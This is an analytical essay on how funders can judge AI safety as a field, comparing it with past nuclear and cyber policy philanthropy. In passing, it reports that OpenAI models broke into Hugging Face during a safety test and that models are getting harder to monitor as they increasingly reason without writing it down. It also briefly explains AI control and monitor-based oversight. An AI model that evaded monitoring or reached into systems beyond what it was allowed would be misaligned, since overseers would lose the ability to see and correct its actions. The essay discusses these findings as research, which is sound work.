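Governments also employ safety specialists, especially at the UK AI Security Institute, and fund some outside research. The institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, part of which comes from companies and philanthropies. In the United States, two federal research agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million. The table leaves these sums out because adding them to the philanthropic total would count some money twice and mix computing credits with cash.

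### Counting people and papers

The simplest measures of a field are its money, people and publications. According to a September 2025 count, AI safety organizations had about 1,100 full-time staff, of whom 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy and other subjects. A similar estimate for 2022 was 400. If the two are comparable, the field grew by about 40 percent a year, and policy work grew fastest.

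The count is rough because it relies on organizations' websites and a personal judgment about how much of their work is AI safety. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said the center had about 18 technical safety staff, not the ten in the count. A reader at a Cambridge research center thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff belonged in the count. One organization is listed twice, with different numbers. The count misses many university researchers who work on safety problems without calling themselves AI safety researchers.

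Counting new people may also overstate how much they add. In the online discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader guessed that about half of those starting in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. Another replied that most people's contribution to AI safety does not come from research. If the first reader is right, a funder could double the number of junior researchers and get little more research done.

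Safety publications have grown faster than staff numbers. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, and labeled 2,328 of them as safety papers. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes the last of that year's conferences.

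Most of this growth came from outside the organizations that AI safety donors support. In a second check, five of nine papers from 2019 listed a known safety organization or funder in their affiliations or acknowledgments, but only 150 of 954 papers from 2026 did, or 16 percent. The check missed some connections, though probably not enough to reverse the trend.

This could be good news for the funders, since a field depends on them less if it attracts researchers they don't pay. But many of the papers are about making models resist manipulation or follow instructions, which companies need for their products. Researchers might have studied those subjects without philanthropic funding.

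Papers are also a poor measure of what the funders pay for. Redwood helped develop AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users. Only nine of the 2,328 papers were mainly about that subject, partly because much of the work appears outside conferences. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field since 2005, funding and research attention rarely changed at the same time, and one often followed the other by years. A funder who compared each year's grants with that year's papers would often miss the effect of the grants, or credit them with work that had started earlier.

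### Seventeen training programs without a comparison group

Funders have put at least $70 million into programs that train people for AI safety careers, according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026). Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined what 17 of these programs had published about their results.

| Published evidence | Programs, out of 17 |
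|---|---|
| A comparison with people who did not take part | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before the program ran | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Warnings about method beside the main result | 2 |

The better-funded programs often gave less detail. BlueDot Impact, which had raised $35 million by Thomas-Walters's count, said 25 percent of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define those roles or say how many graduates it had. AI Safety Camp, which ran on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only program that had paid for an outside assessment and published all of it. A leader of the fellowship MATS replied that the camp did this because it was struggling to raise money. If so, well-funded programs are unlikely to seek independent evaluation unless their funders require it.

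MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors and publishes more than most programs. For its 2024 *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, it surveyed about 157 former fellows, of whom 72 (46 percent) replied. Of those who replied, 78 percent, or about 56 people, were working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the others were doing such work, to 90 percent, if all of them were. The real figure is probably well inside that range, but the survey responses aren't enough to determine where.

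In the same survey, 78 percent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but combining those two answers makes the effect look more certain than it was. Thirty percent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated might well have entered the field anyway, so the program may be reporting its skill at choosing fellows as the effect of training them.

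MATS collected 123 responses in a newer survey in 2025. It sensibly warns that respondents chose to take part, that successful alumni were more likely to answer, and that their views on what MATS did for them are subjective. A larger survey of the same kind doesn't solve these problems.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above a program's admission cutoff with those just below it. The programs already score applicants and have their contact details, and most people's later jobs and publications are public. If 60 percent of those just above the line worked on AI safety 18 months later, and 45 percent of those just below it did too, the program's effect on careers would be about 15 percentage points, although the program could truthfully report a 60 percent success rate.

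With only 20 people on each side of the line, however, a gap of 15 percentage points is a difference of three people. If the program had no effect and about half of each group went into AI safety, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 43 percent of the time. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests pooling the results of several programs. Rejected applicants may also join a different fellowship, in which case the comparison would show how much one program adds to the others, not what they all achieve together. And if a fellow took a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, the field gained nothing from the placement, even if the program changed the fellow's career.

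Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, answered that it mainly aims to get strong people into the field quickly, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. That is a reasonable aim, and a funder who expects powerful AI within a few years should value speed. But measuring speed requires a comparison, just as measuring employment does, because a program can only show that it saved someone a year by estimating when that person would otherwise have started.

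Nobody compared accepted and rejected applicants to MacArthur's congressional fellowship either. Organizations in both fields had turned away enough applicants to make such a comparison possible, but the funders did not insist on one.

### Asking people what drew them in

Coefficient's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 to bring people into work on catastrophic risks, mostly from AI. It tried a different approach in 2020 and 2023, when it surveyed people who were doing such work or seemed likely to. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the team, reports the 2023 results, from 329 respondents.

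The survey asked people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without a list to choose from. Sixty percent named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. University groups came first, with 25 percent, followed by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, with 20 percent. Seven people named the FTX fund. The open question was a good choice because it let respondents name a partner or a book instead of a grantee.

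But nearly everyone in the sample had already entered the field or was moving towards it. The team would also need to survey members who lost interest and went into other work to learn how often a university group changes someone's career. People who would have entered the field anyway could also still remember a group as important.

The result also depends on how much of the field the team funds. If Coefficient supported every university group, anyone who named one would count towards the 60 percent. The figure would rise as Coefficient's share of funding grew, even if the groups had no more effect than before.

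The survey supports the conclusion that many people now in the field went through programs Coefficient paid for and thought those programs mattered. MacArthur never published comparable evidence about its early fellows. The survey is much weaker evidence on whether another dollar would do more good if spent on such programs than on research.

### Policy influence and private evaluations

AI safety funders have published far less about their influence on policy. There seems to be no public study of their policy grants comparable to the one MacArthur commissioned in 2020, in which evaluators asked officials which grantees had affected their decisions.

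Private evaluations may be better. Kidd said that Coefficient had investigated MATS in detail several times but never published the results. In its recruiting appeal, Coefficient also mentions what its staff have learned from watching a decade of grants, partly through private information about grantees. Some of that information should surely stay private, since an official may speak frankly about an adviser only in confidence.

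Kidd also doubted that outside evaluators would do better, because few people understand both evaluation and AI safety and nobody can directly observe how much a program reduces the risk of disaster. Other readers disagreed. An outside team might know less about alignment, but it would have less reason to defend earlier grants. A funder could also publish its criteria and broad results while keeping interviews private, as MacArthur largely did.

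Coefficient has shortened its grant investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, 12 days after first discussing it. Shorter investigations save grantees time, but the funder knows less when it commits the money, so later evaluation matters more.

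### When the funders would stop

MacArthur set target dates for its nuclear program and required its board to review the results. None of the main AI safety funders appears to have published an equivalent set of goals, review dates and reasons for leaving. They publish research priorities, and individual grants have end dates, but a grantee could not learn from either what might lead a funder to abandon the whole field.

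Coefficient Giving comes closest to a general rule with its aim to "keep scaling as long as we keep finding opportunities worth backing." Grantees can infer from this when Coefficient would stop growing, though it has not publicly defined "worth backing." Coefficient also treats the amount it gives as a sign that it is finding good opportunities, but warns that moving money is not its goal. The amount is weak evidence of progress because a funder may also spend more when it lowers its standards or expects to have less time to act.

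There is a good argument against copying MacArthur's target dates, which made its grants look worse than they deserved. Coefficient thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, though it isn't certain, and has a team planning for that possibility. If Coefficient is right, a timetable for leaving in the 2030s would be little use. Its flexibility also lets it move money when the technology changes.

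But an exit plan would matter if AI develops more slowly, because Coefficient would then have built a much larger field in a hurry and might have to decide whether to support it for another twenty years. Coefficient expects new donors and says it is preparing organizations to use their money, but it has not published a plan for what it would do if they don't come.

Smaller funders have already left or changed course, usually for reasons unrelated to the field's progress. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, then $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional difficulties with grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, took over with about $1 million. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that the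 money seems never to have materialized. A newer German fund, backed by the investor Jan Beckers, has promised €50 million over three to seven years, which gives its grantees a rough time limit but no test of success.

### MacArthur's new grants for AI

MacArthur now also funds work on AI. In October 2025 it joined nine other foundations in Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists democracy, education, culture, work and security as its five priorities. Together, the ten foundations plan to spend about $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026.

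The coalition wants ordinary people to have more control over AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) described its aim as reducing developers' control over the technology. The coalition's first pooled grants, listed in Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026), include $500,000 for TechEquity to hold companies accountable for economic harm and $3 million for a program of community discussions about AI in libraries. In September, Humanity AI (2026) invited proposals for another $10 million in grants, limited to education, work and culture.

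Humanity AI uses "security" more broadly than AI safety funders do, and its examples are driverless cars and automated loan decisions. AI safety funders worry more about advanced systems that people can no longer control, or that help someone build a weapon. Both want outsiders to check what companies do, but an organization studying how to keep a powerful AI system under control would not be an obvious candidate for Humanity AI's money.

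MacArthur's own first grants are somewhat closer to its old work on international security. Its announcement, *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*, lists $2 million for the AI Now Institute's work on national security and $1 million for New America, partly for international dialogue on AI. Brookings, where MacArthur supported research on cooperative security in the 1980s, received $2 million for AI policy. The other recipients work on subjects such as journalism, employment and social science.

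MacArthur has also created a Big Bet called AI Opportunity. According to the foundation's *AI Opportunity*, the program will concentrate on the economy and the workforce, particularly young people in Chicago, and on AI for communities and nonprofits. The foundation does not plan to revive its nuclear strategy. It says in *New Work* that it will not reinstate strategies that have ended, although new programs may address related problems.

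AI Opportunity already has a provisional time limit. *Director, AI Opportunity*, the job advertisement posted on NextBillion, offers an initial term of five years with a possible extension. MacArthur was still developing the grantmaking strategy when it described the program in early 2026, so it had not yet set out what the director would have to achieve in that time.

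## How to tell a mature field from a stalled or waiting one

The first director of MacArthur's AI program will serve an initial five-year term, about as long as the nuclear Big Bet had run when the board decided to end it. A field can easily go five years without a policy success, even with very good experts. How much a funder should conclude from such a gap depends partly on how often governments are open to change.

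### What five empty years can show

Suppose that each year has a 10 percent chance of bringing a policy opening, and that a capable field always uses an opening while a stalled field never does. The chance of no opening in five years is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent. A capable field would therefore go five years without a policy success more often than not.

Suppose a funder initially thinks the field is equally likely to be capable or stalled. Out of 200 such fields, 100 would be capable, and 59 of those would have no success after five years. All 100 stalled fields would have none. Of the 159 fields without a success, 59 would be capable, so five years without a success lowers the chance that this field is capable from 50 percent to 37 percent.

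These numbers are invented, and the answer changes a good deal with them. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | Chance that the field is capable |
|---|---|
| Original example | 37% |
| Openings have a 5% chance each year | 44% |
| Openings have a 20% chance each year | 25% |
| Ten empty years | 26% |
| A capable field uses only half of its openings | 44% |
| The funder was 80% confident at the start | 70% |
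| The funder was 20% confident at the start | 13% |

A funder's judgment of the field depends most on the opinion it started with. Someone who had watched the Nunn-Lugar Act take shape in 1991 would reasonably start with more confidence in nuclear experts than a new board member would, and the two would still disagree after five years without results.

Openings also tend to cluster, because a president stays in office for at least four years. If half of all five-year periods had no openings and the other half had a 20 percent chance each year, the average would still be 10 percent. But five empty years would then leave a 40 percent chance that the field was capable.

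A funder can learn more from a field's openings than from the number of years that have passed. One missed opening is stronger evidence against a field than five years without a success. Suppose a funder gives a field a 50 percent chance of being capable. If the funder knows that no opening came, the lack of success is no evidence either way, and the chance stays at 50 percent. If one opening came and the field missed it, the chance falls to 33 percent, even if capable fields miss half of their openings.

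Even a 37 percent chance might justify more grants. It implies about a 15 percent chance of at least one success in the next five years, and five years of grants would cost $87.5 million at the Big Bet's rate of spending. A donor looking for rare, large successes might accept those odds for another Nunn-Lugar Act, but not for a research program on submarine fuel.

### Five tests and how to fail them

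The nuclear record suggests five things a funder can check. The funder should decide in advance what would count as failing each one, because people who like a field can usually find a reason to pass it.

| Test | What would count as failure |
|---|---|
| Survival without the largest funder | Two years after the last payment, groups that officials relied on have closed or lost half their staff, and nobody else does their work |
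| Renewal of people and ideas | Most newcomers leave within five years, and the main proposals are a decade old |
| Uptake by those who decide | Over five years, no official or executive can name a decision that the field's work changed |
| Ability to use an opening | Decision-makers ask for help, and the field has no usable proposal or nobody to explain it |
| Movement in the risk itself | Decision-makers follow the field's advice, and the danger it was meant to reduce grows anyway |

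The exact thresholds are a matter of judgment. A waiting field may see few of its proposals adopted, and the risk it works on may be getting worse, but it should still be able to attract people and update its proposals. If it can't, it will probably have stalled by the time an opening comes.

### Survival in nuclear and cyber policy

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether the nuclear security field survived MacArthur's exit, though one was possible by the beginning of 2026, two years after the foundation's last payments. The evidence shows only that the field has avoided the most obvious kind of failure, since the large organizations are still working.

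Cyber policy is a useful comparison because the Hewlett Foundation planned its exit from that field. From 2014 to 2023, its Cyber Initiative funded work on computer security, encryption, surveillance and privacy. The initiative cost $163.6 million, according to Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), which Hewlett commissioned. MacArthur's Nuclear Challenges cost $130.2 million, including the capstone, by Inside Philanthropy's count.

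ORS Impact noted that Hewlett had not set an exit date when it entered nuclear policy in 2008. Other funders later called its departure abrupt. In cyber policy, Hewlett prepared grantees for the end of its funding and offered them consultants who could help with fundraising.

The evaluators expected the university programs to last. Hewlett had begun its Cyber Initiative with $15 million each for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and Berkeley. The three grants were about 70 percent of the money it had approved by the time of its *Evaluation of network building* (2018). A university can partly support a popular program from tuition, which think tanks don't have. Informing Change could not tell whether the think tanks had enough money to continue. Hewlett was more confident, and wrote in *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* that what the field had built would "persist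 and thrive."

Three years later, the evidence is mixed. The CyberPeace Institute, one of the think tanks Hewlett had treated as anchors, received $300,000 in general operating support from the new Common Good Cyber Fund, according to the Internet Society. Five governments, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, and the Internet Society contribute to that fund. *Announcing the 2026 Common Good Cyber Fund Grantees* (Afonso, 2026) lists another $3.85 million for 14 nonprofits over two years. That is less than an eighth of what Hewlett had spent each year, and much of it pays for practical help, such as protecting journalists from spyware, rather than policy research. The Institute for Security and Technology, which also works on AI and nuclear risk, reported "significant growth" in September 2026 and opened a cybersecurity center.

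Hewlett returned in July 2026, when it announced a plan to spend $100 million through 2031 on security questions in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). Eli Sugarman, a former director of its Cyber Initiative, is running the program while it starts up, according to Quantum Computing Report's *Hewlett Foundation Launches $100M Initiative Targeting AI, Biotechnology, and Quantum Security*. Some of the money is going to people who work on cyber policy. Virtual Routes, which also trains cybersecurity specialists, announced a grant of $1.25 million over three years in *The Emerging Technology and Security Observatory*. Cyber policy was therefore without Hewlett for less than three years, which is too short to show whether the field could have managed on its own.

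AI safety has never lost a funder that most of the field relied on. Its funders could estimate the effect of such a loss by asking each independent organization how many of its staff it could still pay 18 months after losing its largest grant. If most organizations could pay fewer than half their staff, the field would probably fail the test of survival, however fast it had been growing.

Some people told Hewlett's evaluators that the foundation's large early grants may have discouraged other funders, who could have assumed they weren't needed. They thought more would have joined if Hewlett had approached those funders as partners at the start. Coefficient Giving therefore has a reason to look for partners while it is still expanding, since donors may be harder to recruit once a field is known as Coefficient's responsibility.

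### Renewal of people and ideas

The nuclear field does worst on renewal. MacArthur's closing evaluation found that the same people had led the field for decades and that some newcomers were already leaving. MacArthur's list of grantees also changed little. The foundation had funded 88 organizations under the Big Bet by June 2020, and Inside Philanthropy counted 94 for the whole program. If the two counts use the same definition, the last $30 million added only about six grantees, although one of its aims was to bring in new organizations.

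The field's ideas have not changed much either, and deterrence theory was still dominant when MacArthur's grants ended. This doesn't prove that the field has failed, because an old proposal, such as a limit on warheads from 1970, can still be right. But when officials have rejected a proposal for ten years, its supporters need either a new proposal or a reason to expect a different answer.

Hewlett had more success in bringing people into cyber policy. Enrollment rose at the universities it funded, and other universities started their own programs. But demand for graduates with this training remained low. Then, in 2025, the American government's main civilian cybersecurity agency lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce (Geller, 2025, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*). Some of them must have competed with recent graduates for jobs.

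AI safety has grown quickly enough that many of its people must be newcomers. It has also developed new approaches, such as AI control. So it passes this test for now, but in a field that grows by about 40 percent a year, many people can leave without the total falling. Funders would need to follow the people who joined in a given year, say 2023, and count how many still do safety work in 2028.

### Uptake by those who decide

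Nuclear experts can show that policymakers have used their work on narrow questions. Officials confirmed that MacArthur's grantees had influenced decisions on submarine fuel and on plutonium in South Carolina and Japan. This is more than many policy fields can show, though it is far from the worldwide agreement MacArthur wanted.

Hewlett's evaluators found influence on cyber policy hard to trace because experts often advise officials informally or in confidence. Hewlett asked whether it had created the growing interest in cyber policy or benefited from it, and decided that it had done both. That is probably true, but almost any funder of a growing field could say the same.

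The two foundations' goals also help explain why Hewlett could call its exit a success and MacArthur could not. Hewlett had funded organizations across the field rather than particular policy outcomes, and by 2023 the field was larger. MacArthur had promised a stable nuclear regime and an agreement on weapons material. If Hewlett had sought an international treaty against cyberattacks, the verdict on equally good grantees might have been much worse when it left.

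AI safety now has an important example of possible uptake. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31 to monitor the safety of their models. The companies also promised minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. These controls are partly meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.

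This is stronger evidence than a meeting or a citation, because the companies have promised to do something by a date that anyone can check. But the promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies will also hire their own auditors, and they only "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31.

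It is also unclear how much credit AI safety organizations deserve. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. An accident like that could persuade a government to demand audits without any help from a think tank. The Soviet collapse had a similar effect in 1991, but historians can trace how Ashton Carter's study reached the senators. Nobody has yet published such an account of the auditing agreement. An evaluator could start by asking the officials who drafted the agreement where they got the idea.

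Hiring an auditor would show only that the companies had kept their promise. If by the end of 2027 no auditor has caused any of the six to delay, change or restrict a model, the agreement will look more like activity than influence. But the auditors might simply have found nothing wrong, so an evaluator would need to know what they were allowed to examine.

### Ability to use an opening

A funder can judge whether a field is able to use a political opening by looking at what it did with earlier ones. Nuclear experts used the opening of 1991 very well, and they used several smaller ones between 2015 and 2020. The clearest candidate for a missed opening is the brief improvement in relations with North Korea in 2018, but President Trump and Kim Jong Un controlled those talks, and a better policy paper might not have saved them.

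MacArthur's evaluators chose their clearest cases of influence and did not list the times when officials wanted advice and grantees had nothing useful to offer, so the field's record may look better than it was. Still, a stalled field would have had trouble producing even these examples. The nuclear field of 2020 looks more like a waiting field than a stalled one, though its weak renewal could cause it to stall.

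AI safety, by contrast, is not a waiting field. Six leading companies need auditors by the end of December, and the British government is looking for methods that could become technical standards. AI safety organizations have argued for years that outsiders should test AI models, and now they have a chance to show that such tests work.

The methods for measuring and managing AI risks may not be ready. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that fast development and the cost of computing power were straining researchers who evaluate the most advanced models, and that the models' abilities were getting harder to measure. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. Some basic measurements are also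 uncertain. Hewlett is paying $3.4 million for a study of whether AI models' scores on biology tests match their abilities in a real laboratory, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

In 1991 Carter had a finished study to give the senators. The equivalent for AI safety today would be an audit procedure that a company could adopt in January, and enough trained people to carry it out. The field would fail this test if companies gave auditors real access and the auditors could do little more than check that the paperwork was complete.

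### Movement in the risk

Nuclear danger has probably grown since 2016, and MacArthur's closing evaluators wrote that the foundation had left at "a sensitive moment." By the standard in the table, the growing danger is not a failure of the field, because the governments that did most to weaken arms control were mostly ignoring its advice. A better test is a case in which governments followed the advice, such as the Nunn-Lugar program's removal of uranium from Kazakhstan, which is good evidence that the advice was sound.

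This standard protects a field from blame for decisions it opposed, but it could also become a permanent excuse, because experts whom leaders never listen to would never count as failing. So a funder also has to consider whether leaders use the field's advice.

In AI, researchers can measure some of the conditions that affect the risk. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another and stop it before it does harm. The monitor reads the other model's actions and often its written reasoning. This works only if a model's behavior and reasoning reveal what it is doing, a property researchers call monitorability.

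*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to oversee AI systems might change. It warned that this ability would probably erode without effective intervention. By December the institute had tested new models before their release and could compare the results with that warning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

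The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. The institute also says that "alignment is not solved."

This is bad news about the problem, but less clearly about the field. The institute's researchers anticipated the trend and measured it within seven months, which is what a capable field should do. Monitorability is also only one part of the risk, since a model that is hard to monitor may still behave well. The finding would count as a failure of the field if companies adopted the protections safety researchers recommend and monitorability kept falling until monitors no longer worked. For now, it is mainly a warning that a field can attract far more money and people while an important part of its problem gets harder.

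### Where AI safety differs from nuclear policy

Both fields grew with the help of a few large donors, and both try to prevent disasters that nobody can count in advance. In both, a small number of people make the most important decisions. But at least four differences affect how a funder should use the tests.

AI safety researchers can work for the companies that build the technology, which is one reason their field could survive the loss of a large donor. Nuclear policy analysts had no comparable commercial employers. A researcher at an AI company, however, may not be free to publish results that embarrass the company or argue for laws it opposes. If Coefficient left and companies hired most of its grantees' staff, the number of AI safety researchers might hardly change while independent work shrank badly. A test of whether the field would survive a donor's exit should therefore count independent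 researchers separately.

Governments are a partial alternative. The UK AI Security Institute has expertise that few nonprofits can match, and it tests models before their public release. But it says it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers, and the cuts at the American cybersecurity agency show how quickly a government can shrink a team of specialists.

AI safety should be easier to judge than nuclear security because feedback comes faster. Researchers can repeat an experiment on every new model, whereas nuclear experts can't rerun the Cuban missile crisis with better procedures. Each of the frequent model releases also gives a company a chance to adopt or reject a safety method. If a field had a 50 percent chance of an opening each year, and would succeed at one only if it was capable and always if it was, two years without a success would lower the probability that it was capable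 from 50 to 20 percent. A funder of AI safety therefore has less reason than MacArthur had to wait five years before asking hard questions.

AI technology also changes much faster than nuclear weapons do. A specialist who learned to verify warhead limits in the 1980s still has useful knowledge, because warheads are much the same today. A specialist in reading AI models' written reasoning could lose most of that advantage if models stopped writing it down. A nuclear field can perhaps wait ten years for an opening if it keeps training successors. An AI safety field that waited that long would also have to replace most of its methods, so waiting is closer to stalling in AI.

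Some of AI safety's funding, including the OpenAI Foundation's grants and the computing power Nvidia has promised, depends on the AI industry's success. If AI companies lost much of their value, their own safety teams and some of the field's outside funders could cut spending at the same time. A count of funders would then make the field's funding look more secure than it was. Auditing fees could create a similar problem, since an organization that earns most of its income from the companies it checks has a reason to be lenient.

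### The case that the comparison misleads

One objection is that MacArthur's exit is a single case, and people write about it because it was dramatic. A field that lost its main donor and quietly recovered would attract much less attention. Hewlett's Cyber Initiative adds a second case, but two are far too few to estimate how often funder-built fields survive. The nuclear and cyber records can suggest what to look for in AI safety, but not how likely we are to find it.

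The difference in timescales is a more serious problem. The world will need nuclear experts for as long as it has nuclear weapons. But if powerful AI arrives within a few years, AI safety researchers may have to do their most important work before 2030. A funder who believes this could reasonably spend quickly, accept that organizations depend on its money, and worry less about who will lead them in 2045. It might be a mistake for such a funder to pay a research group to spend a year finding other donors.

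This is a good argument against giving every test equal weight. It weakens the case for testing survival and long-term renewal but makes uptake and the use of openings more important, because there would be fewer chances to correct a failure. The argument also depends on a forecast about AI that the same funders admit could be wrong.

AI safety researchers also have more access to decision-makers than nuclear experts did. MacArthur's grantees rarely met the presidents who could save or end a treaty. Many AI safety researchers work inside the companies whose executives decide when to release a model, and others have worked there or know people who do. That access doesn't guarantee influence, because companies have strong commercial reasons to reject advice that would slow them down. But if auditors find serious problems in 2027 and the companies change nothing, AI safety researchers won't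 be able to say, as nuclear experts could in 2020, that they couldn't reach the people in charge.
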